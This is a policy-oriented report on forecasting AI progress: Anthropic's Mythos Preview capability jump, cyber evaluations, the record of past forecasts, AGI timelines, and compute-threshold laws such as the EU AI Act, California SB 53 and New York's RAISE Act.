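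Anthropic calculated a slope ratio to test whether the pace of progress had changed, which a model's distance from the trend line doesn't show. The ratio is the rate of growth after a chosen date, called the breakpoint, divided by the rate before it. Anthropic tried three breakpoints, the release dates of the three models before Mythos Preview. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a ratio of about 4.28.

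The same jump produces both figures because the later breakpoint leaves less time over which to spread it. Suppose every earlier model lay exactly on the line and the new one is *m* months ahead. If the breakpoint is *t* months before the new model, the model has gained *t* + *m* months' worth of progress in *t* months, so

slope ratio = 1 + *m*/*t*

For a lead of 5.8 points at the old rate of 13.6 a year, this gives:

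| Breakpoint | Gain expected on the old trend | Actual gain | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months before (about Opus 4.6) | 2.3 points | 8.1 points | 3.6 |
| 4.4 months before (about Opus 4.5) | 5.0 points | 10.8 points | 2.2 |
| 12 months before | 13.6 points | 19.4 points | 1.4 |

Anthropic's ratios differ somewhat from these because real models do not lie exactly on the line. The higher ratio is especially sensitive to small changes in scores because its slope covers only the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. A rate of 67.4 points a year amounts to a gain of about 11 points over those two months, but the lead Anthropic reported nine days later implies a gain of about 8. Scores can change because Anthropic refits the whole index when it adds models and tests.

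Anthropic made several checks, such as removing groups of benchmarks and repeating the calculation for each past release with only the data available at the time. It concluded that the trend had bent upward, but the size of the bend varied a lot with the data and method. For a single new model, distance from the trend line is a better summary than a slope ratio, which becomes informative only once several models have appeared after the break.

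### Time horizons

A time horizon measures ability by the length of task that a model can complete. The research organization METR (2026) publishes the best-known estimates. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR runs each model about eight times on every task in three collections and measures how long people take to do the same tasks. It then fits a logistic curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of human time. The curve can be written as

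P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Todd gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14 hours at a 50% success rate and one hour at 80%. These imply a *k* of about 0.53 and a success rate of about 41% on a 28-hour task. The large gap between the two horizons is a reason to ask which success rate a forecast refers to.

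The hours in a model's horizon measure how long tasks take a person. A model with a 14-hour horizon usually finishes much sooner than a person would. The trend is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so forecasters measure a lead in doublings. If horizons double every four months, a model with twice the expected horizon is four months ahead.

Wide error bars make such leads hard to establish. METR estimated Opus 4.5's time horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If time horizons double every four months, that interval spans about 14 months of progress, nearly three times the lead that Anthropic measured for Mythos Preview.

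Forecasters tried to predict Mythos Preview's horizon from its benchmark scores. On the day Anthropic announced the model, Donahue's *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (2026) estimated 16 hours, using a formula fitted to 14 earlier reasoning models. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* used AECI scores, which had tracked the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon almost perfectly, and predicted 40.3 hours. Both formulas explained more than 97% of the variation among earlier models, yet their predictions differ by a factor of 2.5, so a close fit to past models is weak evidence that a formula will be accurate for a model outside their range.

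METR's test couldn't settle the matter. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* explains that METR had tested an early version from February or March, while the AECI score belonged to the stronger version that Anthropic launched in April. Testing the April version could not have confirmed a 40-hour horizon either, because METR's longest task takes a person about 30 hours. Todd therefore suggested watching the 80% horizon, which he expected to be around six hours, within the range of METR's tasks. He calculated that a result at that level would represent six months of progress in two months.

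### Tests of hacking ability

A general index can understate a jump in one area, such as the hacking skills that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran some of the first outside tests of the model, including capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag." According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

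AISI also used The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no active defenders, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

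Finishing first is only weak evidence that Mythos Preview is ahead of the trend. *How good is Mythos?*, a blog post from May 2026, points out that Opus 4.6 had already reached step 28 in its best attempt and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in two of ten. Mythos Preview's three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the finishing rates can't distinguish it from GPT-5.5. The post pooled several cyber tests and estimated that Mythos Preview was only 0.75 months ahead of the trend, or 2.6 months at the optimistic end, while GPT-5.5 was 1.36 months ahead.

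A month later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reached a very different figure. It combined about fifteen benchmarks into a cyber version of the ECI and compared the scores with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

The later estimate is more convincing for two reasons. First, some of the early comparisons used the early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. The April version did better, and it completed AISI's harder Cooling Tower simulation in three of ten attempts, after Mythos Preview had failed in AISI's first tests. Second, several of the early benchmarks were nearly saturated. *How good is Mythos?* relied heavily on CyberGym, where Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, but Epoch AI suspects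 that those scores are close to the highest the test allows. The gap was much larger on two new benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which left more room for higher scores.

Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw. In one test on the Firefox browser, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview produced a full working exploit in 70.8% of attempts, compared with 1.2% for Opus 4.7 and 8.8% for the later Opus 4.8. The test left out some of the browser's defenses, and in Anthropic's original run almost every success relied on the same two flaws. Mythos Preview still outperformed earlier models when Anthropic removed those two flaws.

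The evidence for a jump in finding new flaws is weaker. Epoch AI found that 21 organizations reported 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April than the 2025 level, and 262% more in May. However, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with similar funding. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. So the seven-month lead in exploitation shouldn't be assumed to hold for hacking as a whole.

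### The case that Mythos Preview was on trend

The argument that Mythos Preview was close to the trend is stronger for general ability. Epoch AI had not published an ECI score for the model, so *How good is Mythos?* estimated one from the results in the system card. Based only on benchmarks that Epoch AI counts, the estimate was 160.35, about one month ahead of the trend, with a range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead. Replacing a flawed programming benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, with a better one and adding a few others raised the estimate to 161.5, which is two months ahead, with a range of 0.3 to 4.5 months.

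SWE-bench Verified shows how a single test can exaggerate a jump. An OpenAI audit found that at least 16.4% of its problems were faulty, which suggests that a model could fairly score at most about 83.6%. Mythos Preview later scored 93.9%, apparently ten months ahead of the trend. The post's author suspects that the model had memorized some answers. Anthropic says memorization was not the main reason for the model's gains on this family of tests.

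The release date is another weakness. The post used the general release date for other models, but Mythos Preview had only an announcement date. Using a later date would shorten its lead by a month for each month of delay. An earlier date is also arguable, since Anthropic staff had access to a first version from February 24, six weeks before the announcement. The lead is only one or two months, so either change could decide whether the model counts as a jump.

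The choice of benchmarks may explain part of the gap between this estimate and Anthropic's five months. Todd's best guess was that the AECI contains more programming and other tasks in which a model works independently, while the public index depends more on mathematics at the high end. But *How good is Mythos?* also converted the AECI score directly to the public scale, using models that appear in both indexes, and got 161, or 1.6 months ahead of the trend. Although the converted score still reflects Anthropic's choice of tests, most of the lead disappears once the comparison includes models from other companies.

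This suggests that Anthropic was partly catching up. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* gives Opus 4.6 a public ECI score of 156 and a model that OpenAI released in March 2026 a score of 160. Mythos Preview was about five points better than Anthropic's previous best but perhaps only a point or two better than the best model from another company. Someone forecasting Anthropic's next model could reasonably call this a jump, but it is a modest gain for the industry as a whole. However, catching up does not explain the cyber result, because Epoch AI's cyber trend already includes other companies' models.

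### Acceleration or a one-time gain

Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which followed Mythos Preview, fell on the earlier trend line. If Mythos Preview had marked the start of faster progress at Anthropic, they should have risen further above that line. On a common set of 11 tests, Anthropic put Opus 4.7 at 154.1, Opus 4.8 at 155.5 and Mythos Preview at 158.3. Opus 4.7 probably came too soon to benefit from Mythos Preview's help with research, but that explanation is weaker for Opus 4.8.

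Mythos 5 is a better test because it belongs to the same class as Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave it an AECI score of 161.29, with a 95% interval from 157.32 to 165.39. That is a gain of 2.4 points over Mythos Preview in 63 days. At the old rate of 13.6 points a year, the expected gain was 2.3. Anthropic concluded that progress had continued at its old pace from a higher starting point. METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and also found the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, though the tasks were too easy to set an upper limit on the model's ability.

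The match is strong evidence against a fourfold acceleration, but it doesn't rule out a doubling. If growth had continued at 67.4 points a year, the steeper of Anthropic's two slopes, Mythos 5 would have scored about 170, far outside the interval. At 28.8 points a year, it would have scored about 164, which is inside the interval.

Acceleration would matter most if AI were speeding up the research that produces better AI. Anthropic gave several reasons for thinking this had not caused the jump. It interviewed the people behind the main advances, who said they had worked without significant help from AI. It also followed up early reports that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions and found the contributions smaller than first thought. The interviews are the most direct evidence, but Anthropic considers the details too sensitive to publish, so outsiders have to rely largely on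 its word.

Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Overall progress speeds up by less than that, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Anthropic calculated that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger. Todd, who thinks such surveys exaggerate, preferred an estimate of 1.6 times the productivity, which he translated into 1.2 times the pace of progress. If progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, a true fourfold gain would speed up progress by a factor of 1.7 on Todd's figures and about 1.3 on Anthropic's. More importantly, Mythos Preview's effect on productivity is weak evidence of how the jump came about, because the models that could have helped to build it were its weaker predecessors.

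A one-time gain from a larger model fits the scores best. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi took Opus 4.7's place on the old trend line as a sign that Mythos Preview owed its lead to its extra size. If the new class of model added a fixed amount and progress within each class continued as before, the scores would form two parallel lines, one for each class. Todd noted that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which might mean that it was about five times as large. An unusually large increase in size would bring future gains forward, and Anthropic could not repeat it with every release.

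However, outsiders can only infer the model's size, and Anthropic attributes the gains it could identify to human research. Both explanations could be true if the research made a larger model practical or more effective. But if size was the main cause, the next large departure from Anthropic's trend should come with a new class of model. If the main cause was a research advance, the next one could come with any release, and Anthropic could apply the same advance to smaller models.

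### Later models

The gap between the classes lasted into the following generation. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5, the general-release version of Mythos 5. The later Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 on the company's cyber tests and, according to Anthropic, substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of them. The gap has been less durable in programming, where Opus 5.5 leads Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode.

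Progress across the industry seems to have been faster than the old trend since Mythos Preview. The estimates in *How good is Mythos?* imply that the public ECI trend stood at about 159 in early April 2026 and was rising by a little over one point a month. Epoch AI has since recorded a best score of 173. At the old pace, that would have taken ten to twelve months from April, but a model reached it within eight. The public frontier is therefore probably at least two to four months ahead of the old trend, compared with one or two months for Mythos Preview. This calculation is rough because Epoch AI's scores drift as it updates the index (Opus 4.6 has moved from 155.2 to 156). One best score also isn't enough to distinguish a second jump from a steadily faster pace.

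## How well capability forecasts have done

AI progress was already speeding up in late 2024, when many people in the field expected it to slow. Most forecasts made over the next two years were also too low. Forecasters came closest when they extended a recent trend on a familiar test, and did much worse on hacking, biology and research mathematics.

### The expected slowdown of 2024 and 2025

By early 2025, according to Caputo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had reportedly been disappointed by the models from their latest big pretraining runs. Several prominent researchers, including some who had long championed scaling, predicted that the method was nearing its end because developers were running out of good text. One estimate put the world's supply at about 300 trillion tokens, and leading models already seemed to use around 15 trillion. This mattered to governments because regulators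 had counted on using scaling laws to predict roughly what a planned model could do. Caputo warned that AI might keep improving by other means and make rules based on pretraining outdated.

AI abilities kept improving. Todd notes that Epoch AI found its capabilities index rising faster from early 2024, months before the talk that progress was stalling. Around the end of that year, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 raised the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, from 2% to 24%.

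The size of training runs was a poor guide to AI progress in the year after OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated, though they were very unsure, that no leading company had carried out a substantially larger run than the one for GPT-4.5. If they were right, anyone who judged progress by the largest run would have concluded that AI had stagnated for a year, even though GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 at many tasks.

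GPT-5 disappointed some forecasters. The safety organization Redwood Research had seen reasonable arguments for progress in 2025 so fast that the 50% time horizon might reach eight hours by GPT-5's release in August. When that did not happen, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI) before 2029 was substantially less likely. It also said that progress in 2025 was probably somewhat faster than the historical rate, so GPT-5 had fallen short of a forecast well above the trend. Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 14 hours, passed the eight-hour mark about six months after GPT-5.

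Frequent releases can also make steady progress look small. If ability rises by one index point a month and an older model scores 50% on a benchmark with a steepness of 0.1, a successor released two months later scores 55%, while one released two years later scores 92%. Only the later one feels like a new generation, although the pace is the same. People who used o3 already had part of GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4 before GPT-5 came out. Users may also notice little change if they mostly give the model easy work. On tasks where the older model scores 95%, two more points of ability add less than one percentage point to the score.

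### A survey of forecasts for 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast where AI would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the results:

| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
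| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters were unusually optimistic about the speed of AI progress. AI Digest had found most of them through its newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their optimism helped them forecast benchmark scores fairly well. Their largest miss was on Cybench, and Epoch AI suspects two causes, based on the reasons some of them gave: some called the test hard without extending its existing trend, and many thought companies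 would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity and 65% for autonomy, and OpenAI raised both. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks the median was 30%, and OpenAI raised that rating too. A 30% event is not very surprising, but the forecasters' reasoning was mistaken. Many did not expect models to be able to give beginners meaningful help toward such weapons, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 can.

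### Todd's scoring of 18 months

Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with events up to October 2026. Many of the forecasts came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which Todd joined in August 2025. The panel has more than 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists (Forecasting Research Institute, *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*). It also includes 60 superforecasters, who have excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly about geopolitics. Members of the public answer the same questions.

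Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that their six-month promises would have been about right as forecasts for six to 18 months.

One of the largest errors was on FrontierMath. Todd forecast a top score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was higher than most forecasts. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average for every group, but models reached 53% a year before that. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July.

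Forecasts about research mathematics were further off. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an important open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Their median estimate was about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, and OpenAI had announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium problem. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making original discoveries.

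Todd gives two reasons for his low forecasts. In early 2025 he did not know whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between that trend and the older, slower one. He also misread low scores. On an S-shaped curve, a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, although it looks more like a rise from 10% to 12%.

The scoring probably exaggerates how one-sided the errors were. In October, a forecast for the end of 2026 could already have proved too low, but most overestimates could not yet be confirmed. For example, Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue looked too high but had two months left. The AI Digest survey covered a completed year, and its forecasters overestimated programming scores and public concern. Even so, the choice of questions does not easily explain a gap as wide as the one on FrontierMath.

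*AI 2027*, the boldest well-known forecast, erred in the other direction. This scenario, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes AI automating its own development by 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of its authors, calculated in February 2026 that measurable progress was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised their estimate to 75%. At that rate, a year of events in the scenario takes 16 months. Todd therefore counts it among the most accurate forecasts. However, it underestimated revenue, giving the largest AI company $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

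### Why forecasts of human-level AI differ by decades

Most of these forecasts covered a year or two. Longer-range forecasts vary far more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports LEAP members' views on AGI from April and May 2026. Here AGI meant a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Someone who held both of the experts' median views would give AGI about a 40% chance by 2050.

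The panel's experts predicted that the longest 80% time horizon would be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, and its superforecasters predicted 3.5 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview, already close to both forecasts. Anthropic had announced the model two weeks before the survey began, so some of the information that could have corrected the forecasts was public. But the result was about half the six hours that Todd had expected for the model, perhaps because METR had tested an early version.

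Six months later, the AI Futures Project published much earlier dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). All the forecasters said that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

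Lifland and colleagues' largest single source of evidence was an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, described in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was perhaps responsible for 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translated this into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). In August, even the most aggressive version of their own model had given such a speedup a less than 4% chance of happening by November.

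The estimate is uncertain, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. If AI caused 80% of that smaller acceleration, it sped up progress by a factor of about 1.3. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. The scores of Anthropic's models in the months after Mythos Preview were compatible with both a doubled pace and no change, so the case for a doubling depends heavily on data that outsiders can't see.

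The forecasts differ partly because they describe different events. A company could have a superhuman AI researcher internally long before most of a panel agreed that a commercial product could outperform professionals in law, medicine and management. But definitions can't explain the whole gap. AI that surpasses top experts at virtually everything requires more ability than the panel's AGI, and Lifland and colleagues still think it could arrive before 2028. The METR report, which came after the panel's survey, explains only part of the remaining gap. In August, before the report appeared, Daniel Kokotajlo already gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

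Much of the remaining disagreement is about what follows from high test scores. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to speed up the research that improves AI, so that each advance makes the next one come sooner. Someone who expects the same scores can still predict a much later date for human-level machines if they think benchmarks reveal little about messy, open-ended work. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 and people who expected them later did about equally well on the one-year questions. Success at forecasting next year's scores is therefore weak evidence that someone's forecast of when human-level machines will arrive is right.

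The AI Futures Project's forecast dates have also moved a great deal. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only slight changes in August. Frequent updating is good practice, but a government can't base a multi-year plan on a date that may shift by years within a few months.

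### Who foresaw Mythos Preview

News of Mythos Preview came out eleven days before Anthropic announced it on April 7, 2026, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Signals a New Era in AI-Powered Cybersecurity*. Only a prediction made before late March would therefore count as a forecast.

Forecasters who published around that time expected fast progress but did not single out hacking. On April 2, five days before the announcement, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought their forecast dates forward in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, mainly because of faster growth in time horizons, the quality of Opus 4.6 and the commercial success of coding agents. They were right that progress had sped up, but their update would not have led a government to prepare for a model that could break into software.

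In *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a forecaster whose previous article was about the future pace of AI development admits to having "completely failed to anticipate this". The forecaster calculates that if progress stayed about three times as fast, Mythos Preview would have a 50% time horizon of 87 hours, and by the end of 2026 models would complete tasks that take a person several years. The forecaster thought this unlikely and the jump probably an outlier, and the next models' scores supported that judgment. Extrapolating from the jump would have produced an overestimate much larger than the original underestimate.

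The same post quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who wrote that "significantly more capable AIs" were in development at Anthropic and OpenAI. He expected larger or better pretraining to be the main cause of the improvement. His judgment was useful, but he named Mythos, so he was assessing a model he already knew about.

The signs were clearer in cybersecurity itself. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a policy paper published after the announcement, traces the rapid growth in the number of software flaws found by AI. An AI model first found a previously unknown flaw in 2024. Through most of 2025, the reported totals were in single or double digits. Opus 4.6 found more than 500 in open-source software around its release in February 2026, and Anthropic then reported thousands for Mythos Preview. Although such totals partly reflect spending, someone who followed them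 in February could reasonably have expected the next large model to be a serious cyber concern. It would have been much harder to predict that the model would arrive in April and be months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws.

### Which errors matter most to a government

Forecasters can misjudge the general rate of progress, the date of a particular release or which ability will improve most. These errors can occur separately. Mythos Preview's overall score was perhaps only a month or two ahead of the public trend, so a forecaster could have been almost right about general progress and still missed the advance in hacking that led the company to withhold the model.

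Misjudging the general rate of progress does the most harm to slow work, such as writing laws or hiring specialists. If progress runs at 1.4 times the assumed pace, abilities that a government expects in a year arrive after about eight and a half months. Official assessments can become outdated even sooner. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl say they added an interim update to their report for policymakers because a yearly edition was too slow. But past forecasts have mostly underestimated the rate, so a government can partly correct for this by assuming that the faster recent trend will continue.

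Release dates are hard for outsiders to predict, but developers know their plans and can share them with governments. Anthropic's staff had been using a version of Mythos Preview for six weeks before the announcement. Early notice could have given officials most of that time, compared with eleven days for someone who relied on the news.

For a government preparing for a particular release, the most damaging forecasting error is being wrong about which ability will leap. The ability determines which agency should test the model, which experts that agency needs and who has to be warned. A leap in hacking means that power companies and hospitals must repair their software, while a leap in biology requires measures such as stricter screening of DNA orders. Preparing for one does little to prepare for the other, and both take time. IAPS cites a survey of organizations that run industrial control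 systems in which only 15% installed security updates at least once a month, so even six weeks' notice would have been too short for many of the others.

Forecasters have been weakest on cyber capabilities. In the same survey, they underestimated scores on Cybench by 20 percentage points but were almost exactly right about FrontierMath, and later forecasts for FrontierMath were badly wrong too. Governments therefore have little reason to trust a single prediction of the next jump. They can do better by tracking dangerous abilities separately and testing every new model, including small updates, for all of them. By the spring of 2026, the UK government estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. Officials can't use such an estimate to predict which release will bring a jump, but it gives them a reason to start repairing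 software before one arrives.

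## Laws and commitments that use scale or capability as a trigger

Governments can also decide their response in advance. A law or policy can attach duties to any model or company that meets a measurable condition, so officials don't have to decide again each time a larger model appears. The condition can be a compute threshold, which is a set amount of training compute, or a capability threshold, which is a measured level of ability. Such rules make part of the policy forecast a technical one, because once a compute threshold is in force, a model above it will almost certainly trigger the rule regardless of the political climate. The resulting duties are mostly to write documents and file reports.

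### Why lawmakers chose compute

A developer has to reserve chips, electricity and money before a large training run, so it knows in advance roughly how much compute the model will use. Caputo explains that regulators could combine this estimate with scaling laws to prepare for a new model's risks. Because large runs are expensive, a high compute threshold also limits the duties it triggers to a few rich companies.

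The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, lists criteria for the state to consider when it reviews its threshold: developers should be able to tell before training whether the law will apply, the calculation should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the result. A compute threshold makes it fairly easy for developers to tell in advance whether they are covered, but outsiders have more trouble verifying the result because companies rarely publish their figures.

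Compute also measures risk only indirectly. Anderljung and Korinek (2024), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, call it a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, write that no research identifies 10²⁶ operations, the usual American threshold, as the point where models become dangerous. Most supporters of SB 1047, an earlier California bill, saw the same threshold as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

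### The main compute thresholds

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, now revoked, applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers had to tell the federal government about planned and ongoing training, their protections against theft of the model, and the results of tests for dangerous abilities. The order also covered data centers able to perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second, a rate at which a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 12 days. The Commerce Department was supposed to replace both provisional thresholds. The order gave the government little power to act on the information it received. Anderljung and Korinek wrote that it was unclear what officials could have done if they had learned that a dangerous model was about to be released without adequate safeguards.

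The European Union's AI Act sets its compute threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. A general-purpose model above it counts as having "systemic risk" unless the developer can show otherwise. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission's AI Office checks compliance. These duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

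SB 53 bases a developer's duties on the computing power used to train its models and on its revenue. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" has trained such a model, or started to, and together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and summarize its risk assessments when it releases a model. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models. The law defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties. All frontier developers, large or small, must report a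 critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens lives.

Only California's attorney general can sue over violations, for at most $1 million each. Anthropic had revenue of about $65 billion a year in September 2026, so it took in $1 million about every eight minutes. The European maximum fine, 3% of revenue, would be nearly $2 billion for Anthropic. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), ARI objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law took effect in January 2026, but in *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) still describe which companies it should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be as choices for the state to make.

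New York's RAISE Act uses the same two tests. The amended text, in New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by developers. A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement that names its owners and contacts. The office had opened registration by mid-November 2026, when the attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

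| Rule | Compute line | Further test | Who checks | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | None | Commerce Department | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Commission can add smaller models | EU AI Office | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million for the main duties | Office of Emergency Services receives reports, attorney general sues | In force since January 2026 |
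| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million for the main duties | New office in the Department of Financial Services, attorney general sues | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. It goes further than the other two states' laws by requiring outside evaluation, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The state laws could be short-lived. A December 2025 executive order set up a federal task force to challenge state AI laws, and the White House has asked Congress to override those it considers cumbersome. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

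### When models cross the line

If frontier compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, a model that uses *C* operations today will have a successor at the threshold *T* after

*t* = log(*T*/*C*) / log *g* years.

For a model trained with a tenth of the threshold compute, this gives about 20 months if compute grows fourfold a year and about 17 months if it grows fivefold. Anderljung and Korinek cite a historical rate of 4.2, which gives 19 months. The American threshold is ten times the European one, so the largest models should reach the American threshold about a year and a half after the European one.

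OpenAI's releases provide a rough check on the formula. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4 and came out 23 months later, a few months later than the formula predicts. Growth in compute then seems to have paused for about a year. The formula works as a long-term average but can be wrong by a year or more about when a particular threshold is crossed.

A fixed compute threshold also covers more and more models that are no longer at the frontier. If the threshold equals the largest training run at the time it is set, and the largest run grows fourfold each year, the threshold will equal 1% of the largest run after 3.3 years. The law will then apply to any developer that uses at least 1% of the leader's compute for a training run.

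Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed fixed compute thresholds. By the end of 2028, they expected 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶, with 90% confidence in each range. The number of models newly crossing each threshold would grow every year. They also considered a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year, but a developer could not be sure whether its model was covered without knowing what its rivals had trained.

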